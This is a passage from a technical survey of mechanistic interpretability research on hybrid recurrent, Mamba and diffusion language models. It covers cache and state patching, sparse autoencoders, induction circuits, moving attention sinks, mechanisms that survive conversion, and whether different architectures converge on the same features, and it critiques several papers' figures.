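| Falcon-H1 34B | 0.85, 0.00 | 0.25, 0.41 | 0.33, 0.18 |

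Most models could still look things up with only the attention cache, but they did not follow the instruction about language. When they had only the recurrent state, they followed the instruction but could not look anything up. Purely recurrent models can recall some information from their states, so this complete failure suggests that hybrids learn in training to rely on attention for exact recall.

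Deleting half of a model's memory creates a condition that was absent from its training, which could partly explain the failures. The group therefore also combined the cache from one context with the state from another, so that both halves were intact. The two contexts contained different dictionaries and specified different output languages. Qwen3.5-4B and 9B always gave the value from the cache's context in the language specified in the state's context, and Kimi Linear did so in 98 to 100 percent of cases.

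The pattern is weaker in larger Falcon-H1 models, which run attention and Mamba side by side in each layer instead of alternating them. In the 34-billion-parameter version, the mixed memory produced the expected combination only 71 to 72 percent of the time, and the cache preserved the persona better than the state did. The cache also did better in the 7-billion version, by a small margin. The abstract's claim that persona survives in the state is true of the smaller models it features. The group tested the largest models with a single random seed, so the figures for those models are less certain.

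The group told Qwen3.5-9B to answer only in a given language, then asked which language it should use. With only the attention cache, the model gave the language's English name 90 percent of the time and its name in the language itself 5 percent of the time, so it usually reported the instruction without following it. With only the recurrent state, those figures were 10 and 95 percent. A researcher who read only the attention layers of such a model could find the instruction and still not know whether the model would follow it.

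The state does keep some information about the words the model has read. The group gave models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether "sleep" was on the list. With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes 87 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for unrelated words. With only the cache, it never made this mistake. With only the state, it also accepted "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight" 32 percent of the time. This effect was smaller, since it accepted such words 5 to 18 percent of the time when only one of the two parts had appeared. The error resembles the interference between Anna's and Anne's room numbers. The result is less clear for the largest Qwen model, which accepted related words 29 percent of the time with either the state or the cache alone.

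Afendulev and colleagues found that the recurrent state is useless for retrieval, while Zeng and colleagues found that it determines what the model retrieves, because the two groups intervened at different points. Afendulev and colleagues deleted the state left by the context but let the model read the question normally, so the recurrent layers could still identify the key in the question. Zeng and colleagues copied the state after the model had read the question. Together, the results suggest that the dictionary's contents stay in the cache and the recurrent layers supply the word to look for.

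Consistent with this account, retrieval failed when Afendulev and colleagues kept the cache for only the lower half of Qwen3.5-4B's attention layers. According to Zeng and colleagues, the readers in that model are layers 19, 23 and 27, all in the upper half.

### A silent software error

Afendulev and colleagues also found that standard software can spoil this kind of experiment without warning. Most public implementations of hybrid models use a restored recurrent state only when they receive tokens one at a time. If a researcher passes in the whole question at once, the program ignores the restored state and starts from zero.

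The model then seems to have forgotten everything, and the researcher may conclude that recurrent layers carry no information. Ordinary controls don't catch the error, because a model with its own cache intact can still answer well. To catch it, the group ran each model with the restored state and with a blank one, and checked that the logits differed. In one model, the difference was exactly zero until they fed in the question token by token, which raised it to 12.1. Anyone who patches a recurrent state needs this check, though it is rarely necessary for a KV cache.

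### Steering Mamba through a bottleneck

Mohan and colleagues tried to use interpretability tools to improve a recurrent model as well as explain it, working mainly with a 24-layer Mamba of 130 million parameters. A method that splits a network's weights into sparsely used parts pointed to layer 20 as a bottleneck, where varied information has to pass through few parameters. Removing the gate that controls the step size Δ in that layer changed 45 percent of the model's predictions.

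They then looked for activations in layer 20 that vary strongly with these updates and selected 668 of 768. They multiplied 435 of them by 5 and another 155 by 2, without changing the weights. They report an average improvement of 8.27 percent across seven recurrent or similar models and six benchmarks, with settings tuned once per model on general text.

There are reasons to doubt how much this shows. The intervention amplifies 590 of the layer's 768 activations, so it is not narrowly targeted. The paper reports an average improvement of 23.32 percent for Mamba and a largest improvement of 17.5 percent, but the average can't exceed the largest if they measure the same thing. It also reports the largest gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions, yet its comparison of layers gives 72.5 percent for both the steered model and the original.

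The evidence on long texts is weaker still. The group cut LongBench v2 to 256 tokens per question, so their version doesn't test the ability to use a long document. The 130-million-parameter Mamba scored 100 percent on it, while Kimi Linear, with 48 billion parameters, scored 35.0 on the standard version.

In an appendix, Mohan and colleagues compare circuits in Mamba with those in a transformer. They report an activation similarity of 0.78, a functional similarity of 0.23 and an overall "architectural equivalence" of 0.57, and they say only 5 percent of features can transfer from one to the other. They conclude that features that look alike in the two designs often encode different information.

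If that were right, it would be a serious problem for applying findings from transformers to recurrent models. But the appendix doesn't define the scores, so readers can't tell what a functional similarity of 0.23 means or how two transformers would score against each other. Mamba was also trained on the Pile, a large general collection of text, while the comparison GPT-2 was trained on WikiText-2, a much smaller set of Wikipedia articles. Differences between the models could come from the data.

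The paper's claim about facts has a similar weakness. When Mohan and colleagues disturbed the activations linked to nine kinds of fact, Mamba's perplexity on those facts rose by 46 to 475 percent, while the transformer's fell for seven of the nine. They take this as a sign that Mamba concentrates facts in a few places. It could equally mean that they hadn't found the right activations in the transformer, since damaging the place where a fact is stored shouldn't make the model better at recalling it.

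### Sparse autoencoders for Qwen3.5

Alibaba built the largest set of ready-made tools described here for a hybrid family. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by its Qwen Team, introduces SAEs for every layer of three Qwen3 transformers and four Qwen3.5 hybrids, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. Alibaba Cloud's announcement says the team trained the SAEs on half a billion tokens sampled from the models' own pretraining data.

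The team used the same procedure for both families, which is some evidence that SAEs don't depend on attention. Instead of using the penalty on feature strengths described earlier, each SAE keeps the 50 or 100 strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are a well-matched pair because both have a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, and their SAEs have dictionaries of the same size, about 65,000 features.

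The quality of the two sets is harder to compare. The team says almost all the SAEs have a negligible number of dead features (ones that never become active), but an SAE can pass that test and still reconstruct activations badly or learn features that mean little. The team's two steering examples and its classifier for toxic English text all use Qwen3, so their success doesn't guarantee that the same methods will work on the hybrids. One of the steering examples switches off a Chinese-language feature to stop Chinese words from appearing in English answers. The classifier uses only a handful of features and has an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.90.

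Outside tests have the same gap. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well six of the Qwen-Scope SAEs reconstruct activations, and all six are for Qwen3-8B.

A fair comparison would also have to account for outliers. The Qwen Team left extremely large activations out of the training data because they make training unstable, and says they were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. If a test removes many more of these tokens from one family than from the other, the scores will differ for reasons that have little to do with the features. The hybrids may have an advantage here, but the report doesn't attribute the difference to recurrent layers, and the two families differ in other ways.

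The set also leaves out the parts that are new in a hybrid. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, while similar collections for Gemma and Llama also cover the outputs of attention and feed-forward parts. To find which features the Address block of Qwen3.5-9B writes, a researcher would have to compare the residual stream before layer 16 and after layer 18. The feed-forward parts of those layers also write to the stream, so the comparison would mix their contribution with that of the recurrent layers. These SAEs also can't read the word the model is about to look up while it is still in the recurrent state.

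## What has been found inside diffusion language models?

Small diffusion language models learn induction, and they can copy from later text as well as earlier text. SAEs and steering work on diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though these models' attention patterns shift from pass to pass. Converting an autoregressive model to diffusion keeps some of its mechanisms and moves others to different layers.

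### Induction in both directions

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained pairs of small transformers with one, two or three attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The models in each pair had the same design and training text. One predicted the next token under a causal mask, and the other filled in masked tokens using the text on both sides.

Catruna and Radoi tested copying with a text made of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens. They masked some tokens in one copy and measured how much the repetition raised the log probability of the right token, compared with a text that didn't repeat. Masking tokens in the second copy tested copying from earlier text, and masking them in the first tested copying from later text.

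The two-layer diffusion models gained 4.13 nats when copying from the past and 4.07 when copying from the future. A gain of 4.13 nats makes the right token about 62 times as probable. One-layer models of either kind gained almost nothing. In the deeper models, the ability to copy appeared abruptly after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps, and slightly earlier in the diffusion models.

The diffusion circuit has one more part than the standard induction circuit. In the sequence A B C D A _ C D, the model has to fill the gap with B. In the first layer, a previous-token head records which token comes before each position, and a next-token head records which token comes after it.

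| Position | Token | From the previous-token head | From the next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | "A is before" | "C is after" |
| 3 | C | "B is before" | "D is after" |
| 6 | mask | "A is before" | "C is after" |

Induction heads in the second layer match the gap at position 6 with position 2 because the neighbouring tokens are the same, and copy B from position 2 into the gap. If the gap were at position 2 instead, the same match would let the heads copy B from position 6.

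Every masked position holds the same mask token, so the query has to come from what the first layer wrote there, not from the current token as in the standard circuit. Catruna and Radoi confirmed this by splitting the induction heads' attention scores into parts. The largest part was always the one in which the same first-layer head supplied both the query and the key.

In ablation tests on the two-layer models, removing either first-layer head lowered the score by 1.6 to 2.5 nats, from about 3.7. (For this analysis, the researchers used versions fine-tuned to work without the usual rescaling of layer inputs, which lowered the scores a little.) They also tested the models on text with conflicting clues about how to fill a gap between X and Y. Elsewhere in the text, A followed X in one passage, and B preceded Y in another. The models gave A and B nearly equal probabilities. Removing the previous-token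 head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A.

Access to the tokens on both sides of the gap explains the diffusion model's advantage. The two-layer diffusion model scored 4.39 nats with both sides visible, but only 2.23 when the four tokens to the right of the gap were also masked. Its autoregressive counterpart scored 3.46. The diffusion model was also the weaker language model overall, with a perplexity of at most 117.5 compared with 64.5, which may partly explain why it scored lower than its counterpart when the tokens to the right were masked.

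### The implicit timestep

Diffusion training masks a different share of the text each time, and the models don't receive that share as an explicit input. Catruna and Radoi trained a linear probe to predict it from the residual vector at a single position. The probe explained none of the variation before the first attention layer, but 82 to 91 percent after it in all six models tested. One layer is enough in principle, because if a head attends evenly to every position and its values mark which tokens are masks, the average it outputs is the share of masks. Catruna and Radoi call this information an implicit timestep because it indicates how far the text is from completion.

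To find out whether the network uses its encoding of the share of masks, the researchers kept the text around a gap fixed and masked more tokens far away. The entropy of the prediction rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats, so the model became less certain. This is weak evidence, because the extra masks also hid text that might have helped. In a more direct test, the researchers copied the component that encodes the share of masks from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one. This closed 13 to 88 percent of the difference in entropy between the runs, about 40 percent on average. Patching a random direction of the same size had little effect.

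The induction circuit hardly depends on the share of tokens that are masked. With two neighbours visible on each side of the gap, the score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71 nats, as masking increased to 90 percent. It fell to about 0.5 nats when the neighbours were masked.

The implicit timestep could mislead a researcher who trains a probe on activations from many passes. A probe meant to detect uncertainty, for example, might instead detect how many masks remain.

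Both findings come from models with at most three layers and no feed-forward parts, and the induction test used random tokens. Catruna and Radoi don't claim that the circuit explains in-context learning on real text. They also warn that models trained with random tokens as noise may learn neither mechanism. DiffusionGemma is trained this way, so it has no masks to count.

### Sparse autoencoders across noise levels

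In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two larger diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. For comparison, they trained similar SAEs on the autoregressive models Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Dream was made by retraining Qwen2.5 7B, so those two models are a closer match than LLaDA and Llama 3.

The group masked each passage at a random rate, as in diffusion training, and ran the model once. They trained one set of SAEs on activations at masked positions and another on activations at visible positions. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and covered one of six layers.

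Many features had clear meanings. One responded to the letters "ht". Given only that description, a second language model predicted exactly which test passages would activate it. Other descriptions were poor. For a feature said to respond to the letter "e", the second model chose all 14 passages, but only four activated the feature.

The group also replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the change in the model's loss. In autoregressive models, this usually raises the loss because the reconstruction leaves something out. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, reconstructions built from few features lowered it. A faithful reconstruction should leave the loss unchanged, so the SAE altered the computation in a way that happened to help. Wang and colleagues present the lower loss as a favourable result but don't establish how the SAE produced it. In deeper layers,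 SAEs that used too few features did more harm.

To steer Dream, the group added a feature's direction to the model's activations at every position in each of 30 passes. The steering score was the change in how strongly the text expressed the feature's concept, plus 0.3 times the relative improvement in perplexity, so a loss of fluency lowered it. The table shows the better of the two Dream SAEs at each layer.

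| Layer | Qwen2.5: concept gain | Qwen2.5: overall score | Dream: concept gain | Dream: overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Up to layer 14, steering changed the concept about equally in both models. Dream mostly scored higher overall because its text stayed more fluent. Its concept gain was clearly higher only in the two deepest layers. The paper reports that diffusion models typically score two to ten times higher in deep layers, but at layer 23 Dream's score is only 1.6 times Qwen's, and at layer 27 Qwen's score is negative, so the ratio is not meaningful. The group matched the range of steering strengths but not the number of interventions, as Dream received the direction again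 in every pass, which may explain part of its advantage.

SAEs trained on the base version of Dream also worked on the version trained to follow instructions, except at layer 27. Researchers may therefore be able to reuse most of a model's SAEs after each round of fine-tuning.

### Attention sinks that move

In autoregressive transformers, many heads give much of their attention to a token with little meaning, usually the first. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation that a head's softmax weights must sum to one, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no token is a good match. The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it.

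Diffusion models also have attention sinks, but many of them move. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) tracks them in LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA, a text-and-image model built from LLaDA. LLaDA's sinks tend to shift right as it completes successive blocks, and often fall on punctuation, whitespace or masks. Dream's tend to start at the rightmost mask and move left. MMaDA's mostly stay in place. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) finds that moving sinks, like the sinks in autoregressive models, have the smallest norm of any token, so the two kinds may have a similar origin.

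Rulli and colleagues then blocked attention to the strongest sinks while the models worked on GSM8K arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage they answered correctly.

| Sinks blocked | Dream 7B | LLaDA 8B | MMaDA 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 76 | 54 | 85 |
| 1 | 79 | 75 | 53 | 2 |
| 5 | 78 | 73 | 54 | 2 |
| 10 | 75 | 55 | 37 | 1 |

Blocking one sink ruined the autoregressive model's performance but barely affected the diffusion models. Dream lost three percentage points, although the paper's text gives a drop "smaller than 1%" for all the diffusion models. The researchers suggest that a diffusion model can postpone any prediction that depended on the blocked sink, whereas an autoregressive model has to write the next token anyway.

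The procedure may exaggerate the difference. The group used the attention pattern from each pass to choose which positions to block in the next, so if a sink had moved, they blocked a position that no longer mattered much. This was unlikely with Llama, whose sink stays at the first token. LLaDA's sinks often stay in place for several passes, so moving sinks can't fully explain the difference. Blocking the sinks found in the current pass would be a stricter test.

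Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, call the same movement "attention floating". In one example, the most attended position in the first layer moved from about 17 to 34 after pass 14, and to 46 after pass 26. They argue that attention follows the structure of the text in shallower layers and increasingly follows its content in deeper ones. Heads that retrieve relevant words are mostly in the middle and deep layers.

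The two groups disagree about which tokens become sinks. Dai and colleagues found that masks make up about 2 percent of sinks, while Rulli and colleagues found that they make up 37 percent of LLaDA's sinks. A difference in method may account for much of the gap. Dai and colleagues averaged the heads in each layer before looking for sinks, which can hide a sink that only a few heads use, while Rulli and colleagues examined each head separately.

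Dai and colleagues also claim that floating attention explains why diffusion models make better use of documents in their prompts. Adding retrieved documents raised average scores on question-answering tasks by 13.2 points for Dream and 25.7 for LLaDA, compared with 7.4 for a Llama model and 9.6 for a Qwen model. The diffusion models were also less sensitive to where the relevant document appeared, and when the researchers moved that document, the models' attention moved with it.

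The models compared differ in many ways besides how their attention moves. Dream gained only 3.6 points more than Qwen, and it started from a lower score. The group didn't test whether holding the floating positions still removed the benefit. If Rulli and colleagues are right that blocking sinks does little harm, the moving sinks may not cause the benefit.

### What survives conversion

Retraining an autoregressive model for diffusion could leave its circuits intact or replace them. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared Dream with Qwen2.5 7B, and DiffuLLaMA with Llama 2 7B, the model it was made from.

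They used four tasks. A model can solve two of them from the preceding text. In indirect-object identification, it chooses the right name, and in "greater-than", it gives a year later than one already mentioned. The other two tasks constrain the whole answer. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 6 × (8 − 4) = 24. In infilling, it supplies a missing phrase that fits the text on both sides.

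For each task, the group chose 500 examples that both models in a pair answered correctly. They used a fast approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each connection between components affected the answer, then kept the 1,000 strongest connections in each model. The table shows how many of these connections the two models share, calculated from the paper's overlap ratios, and the average layer of the computation before and after conversion.

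| Task | Qwen and Dream: shared | Qwen to Dream: average layer | Llama and DiffuLLaMA: shared | Llama to DiffuLLaMA: average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves old mechanisms where they still suit the task and reorganises them where the model has to consider the whole answer. The mechanisms' average layers support this better than their shared connections do. In both model pairs, the mechanisms for Countdown and infilling moved to much earlier layers, while those for indirect-object identification did not. But Dream shares more connections with Qwen on infilling than on indirect-object identification, whereas the conclusion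 implies it should share fewer.

The shared connections matter for choosing names, since removing them reduced accuracy to 28.1 percent, while removing the same number of unshared connections left it at 92.4 percent. On Countdown, disabling selected components in layers 2 to 8 of a converted model reduced accuracy from 91.2 to 35.2 percent, while control ablations reduced it only to 89.4 percent.

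Two figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with the rest. The unablated Countdown score of 91.2 percent is far above Dream's 47.7 percent on the full set, and the paper doesn't explain how the test examples differed. The infilling result also rests on an inconsistent measurement. Dream's average layer was 3.8 with three passes, but about 10.6 in a separate check with either two or four. The latter is still earlier than Qwen's 13.7, but by much less.

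The name task also makes preservation likely, because the model fills a single mask at the end of a sentence in one pass, which is almost the same as predicting the next token. The study includes no autoregressive model that received equally long further training, so some of the changes may come from new data instead of diffusion.

Conversion also appears to spread work across more components. In Qwen and Llama, the group found heads whose outputs pointed strongly towards particular names, such as "Dan" or "Jerry". Some of the most influential components in Dream pointed towards other proper nouns, such as "Kremlin", though DiffuLLaMA kept some name heads. If this pattern holds generally, researchers who look for one specialised head at a time will explain less of a converted model than of the original. Because converted models inherit parts from the originals, they are also poor evidence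 that models with different designs independently learn the same solutions.

### One pass, the whole path or the order of writing

Wang and colleagues tested Dream on 800 GSM8K questions with three rules for choosing which token to fix next. All three tests used the same weights and 128 passes, with one token fixed in each pass. Dream answered 8 percent of the questions correctly when the sampler chose positions at random, and 59 percent when it chose those with the lowest entropy. The third rule, which favoured positions where the best prediction was well ahead of the second best, gave 56 percent.

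An explanation of a single pass can't account for this difference, because the sampler's order determines which texts the network receives in later passes. But Catruna and Radoi studied single passes, and Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on them.

Following the whole path means repeating the analysis at each pass and connecting the results. In a plain masked model such as LLaDA, only the sampler's choices link the passes. DiffusionGemma also links them through vectors carried from one pass to the next.

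*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) says many standard tools should work on the model because it is mostly an ordinary transformer. But the logit lens worked poorly on its middle layers between passes, and the paper leaves patching across passes as an open problem. It also suggests that some components may specialise in early passes and others in late ones. Kong and colleagues found little sign of a sharp division like this in Dream and DiffuLLaMA. More than 70 percent of the important components were the same from one pass to another, and most of the variation was in the connections between them. They averaged their main results over passes, which is reasonable if the components are stable but could hide a connection that matters in only one pass.

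Researchers also have to decide how to define a feature over time. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) compares approaches developed for diffusion models in general. One trains a separate SAE for each step and matches the features afterwards, which risks mismatches. Another uses one dictionary for all steps. The paper's own method assigns a single set of feature strengths to the whole sequence of steps, so each feature describes a change over time. The examples it cites for diffusion don't show that this works for text. For language models, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) records SAE features at every pass in four models, including Dream and LLaDA, to find when features for sentiment, topic and style emerge. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures how far the final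 text is settled at a given layer and pass.

Features can also help researchers study the order in which a model fills in tokens. Wang and colleagues compared the strongest features at each position from one pass to the next under three ordering rules. When the order was random, these features changed little. Under the other two rules, which were more accurate, features at masked positions changed early and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing after the sampler had fixed the token. The group suggests that such measurements could help researchers design better rules. However, the study compared only three rules, two of them similar, so the link between feature changes and accuracy is a correlation that other differences between the rules could explain.

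The activations for a word in Dream can keep changing after the sampler has fixed the word, so a claim about how the model represents that word has to specify which forward pass is meant.

### Results at the scale of released models

The most detailed mechanism comes from the smallest networks, and the largest released model in these studies has had the least analysis.

| Finding | Largest models tested | Main evidence |
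|---|---|---|
| Induction from past and future text | Three attention layers | Ablation and analysis of weights |
| Implicit timestep | Three attention layers | Probing and patching |
| SAE features and steering | LLaDA 8B | Reconstruction and intervention |
| Moving attention sinks | LLaDA 8B, MMaDA 8B | Observation and blocking |
| Better use of documents through floating attention | LLaDA 8B | Comparison between models |
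| Mechanisms preserved or moved by conversion | Dream 7B, DiffuLLaMA 7B | Estimated effects and some ablation |
| Difficulty with the logit lens | DiffusionGemma 26B | A brief attempt |

The findings about SAEs and sinks come from LLaDA and Dream, which are full language models rather than toy networks, though both are research models that use masks as noise. The induction circuit might take a different form even in Dream. Rulli and colleagues explain that Dream makes each prediction at the position before the gap, as an autoregressive model does. When that position holds a visible token, an induction head could build its query from that token, much as in the standard circuit.

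None of the detailed studies covers DiffusionGemma, whose noise is random tokens, and none of these experiments tested Inception's commercial Mercury models.

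## Do different designs trained on the same text arrive at the same mechanisms?

A small Mamba model and a small transformer trained on the same text learn features that match almost as well as those of two transformers trained from different random seeds. The Mamba model and the transformer also copy repeated text by the same rule, but use different parts to do it. For diffusion models, the evidence comes mostly from tiny networks or from models that began as autoregressive transformers, so it is harder to tell whether they learned the same mechanisms independently or inherited them.

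The idea that different networks arrive at similar solutions predates all these designs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks, that analogous features and circuits form in different networks. They called this universality and described it as speculative and in need of much more testing. If it holds for language models, much of what researchers know about transformers should still be true of their successors. But "the same mechanism" can mean three things, and each would let researchers reuse something different.

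| Claim | In the case of induction | What researchers could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Same features | Both models represent "A came just before" | Lists of features to look for |
| Same algorithm | Both find the earlier A and copy what followed it | Explanations of behaviour and predictions of when it fails |
| Same implementation | Both use a previous-token head and an induction head | Circuit diagrams and the places to intervene |

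### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known argument for convergence is about features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if they differ in design, objective and kind of data.

Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, because each model has its own axes. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each model treats as similar. They give both models the same n inputs, find the k nearest neighbours of each input in each model's activations, and measure the overlap:

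score = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of neighbours of input i in model A. Suppose k is 3, and the nearest neighbours of a sentence about cats are sentences about dogs, lions and mice in one model, and about dogs, lions and sofas in the other. The sentence about cats then scores 2/3. To compare a language model with a vision model, the group gave captions to the language model and the matching pictures to the vision model.

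Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Huh and colleagues suggest several causes. Each extra task rules out some representations, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised case. A contrastive learner is a network trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, the dot product of its vectors for a and b approaches

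f(a)ᵀf(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

If "lock" appears near "key" eight times as often as expected by chance, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.08. Any learner of this kind that reaches the optimum on the same text learns the same dot products, whatever layers it has.

This proof applies to an idealised world in which each kind of data captures everything about the underlying events, and to a training objective different from those of autoregressive and diffusion models. It also covers only how similar a network's vectors for "lock" and "key" are, so it doesn't show that two networks would use those vectors in the same algorithm.

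Huh and colleagues also mention that models converge partly because researchers share goals and favour designs that suit the available chips. Some of the agreement between today's models may therefore come from their similar design, and recurrent layers change that design.

### How much of the convergence survives criticism

Some of the reported convergence was an artefact of measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their activations are unrelated. Many measures start from the covariance between two sets of activations. If the sets are independent, with widths d_A and d_B, the expected squared size of that covariance matrix is

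d_A d_B / (n − 1)

and not zero. Wider models therefore look more alike by chance. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs to choose from.

To correct for both effects, the group repeatedly shuffled the inputs to one model, making the pairings meaningless, and recorded the best score each time. They set a threshold τ that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded and rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ. With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20.

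Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Even when models agree on which inputs are neighbours, the agreement may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that Huh and colleagues looked for 10 neighbours among only 1,024 inputs, so two models could agree because the sample contained no closer matches. With 15 million inputs, the agreement score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a captioned picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car in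 the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make.

Scores for models trained on the same kind of data held up much better, staying between 0.35 and 0.62 with a million or more inputs. In a separate test, six language models agreed closely on how similar captions for the same kind of object are to one another, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Koepke and colleagues' results weaken the claim that text and images lead to the same representation, but they support agreement between language models, which is what matters for moving from transformers to newer designs. However, the language models in Gröger and colleagues' test (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) are all autoregressive transformers, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of shared text from that of shared design.

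Later work disputes how far the agreement extends. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, link all the inputs in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then count the links the two models share. This overlap also grew as models became more capable, which suggests that they agree on more than local neighbourhoods. The group then gave each shared link a weight that depends on its lengths D_A and D_B in the two models, after putting both on a common scale:

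w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

Here τ sets how strict the comparison is. As the group made it stricter, the agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened. But at the strictest setting, where τ is 0.0001, lengths that differ by 1 percent get a weight of practically zero, so a low score there would not rule out a useful resemblance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the idealised proof implies that distances should agree, but that the nearest-neighbour measure does not test this.

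*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how representations affect a model's output. For each word, it finds the direction at a chosen layer that most increases a transformer's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. A single rotation, fitted on some words, approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, and it also works for words left out of the fitting. Rotating a word's direction into an image generator's text input changed the object in the picture. This may not be stronger agreement than You and colleagues found, even though rotations preserve distances, because the match is approximate and concerns the effects of single words, whereas You and colleagues compared activations for whole inputs.

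*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that all these scores also depend on the test inputs. Two designs that look alike on encyclopaedia captions might look different on computer code.

### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether different designs learn the same features. It compares Pythia-160M, a 12-layer autoregressive transformer, with a 24-layer Mamba model that has 130 million parameters. Both models were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and both have a residual stream 768 numbers wide.

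The group trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of both models. They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every Pythia feature i, they searched all layers of Mamba for the feature whose responses correlated best:

ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, w_j)

Here v_i lists the strengths of Pythia feature i over the million tokens, and w_j does the same for Mamba feature j. A correlation of 1 means the two features rise and fall together on every token.

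Two SAEs can differ even when they are trained on the same model. To get baselines for the result, the group repeated the search with a second set of SAEs for the same Pythia, and with another Pythia trained from a different seed.

| Searched for matches to Pythia's features | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia | SAE seed | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia | Model seed and SAEs | 0.76 |
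| Mamba | Design, training run and SAEs | 0.74 |

Changing the design lowered the average similarity between features by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Over 60 percent of Pythia's features matched Mamba's about as well as they matched those of a Pythia trained from a different seed. When the researchers compared individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity, so the result depends heavily on which unit is compared.

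Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia usually had its best match around layer 8 of Mamba, which has twice as many layers. The group repeated the comparison with a recurrent RWKV model of 169 million parameters and got similar, though slightly lower, results.

Simple features matched better than complex ones, which the average doesn't show. Over 30 percent of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but features with correlations near 1 typically respond to single tokens, such as an opening bracket. Two models with the same tokenizer would almost inevitably represent those. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below 0.2 usually had no clear meaning. Wang and colleagues try to allow for this by subtracting each feature's score against the other Pythia from its score against Mamba. This correction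 is sensible, but even with it, a correlation of 0.5 isn't evidence that two features mean the same thing.

The comparison also slightly favours Mamba. Its 24 layers give each Pythia feature 589,824 possible matches, compared with 294,912 in the other Pythia. Chance correlations over a million tokens are usually tiny, but a larger set can contain more genuine near-matches. Limiting both searches to the same number of features would show whether the gap is really only 0.02.

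A crosscoder matches features during training instead of afterwards. It is a kind of SAE that reads the activations of two models at the same token and rebuilds both from one list of feature strengths z, using a separate dictionary for each model:

h_A ≈ D_A z,  h_B ≈ D_B z

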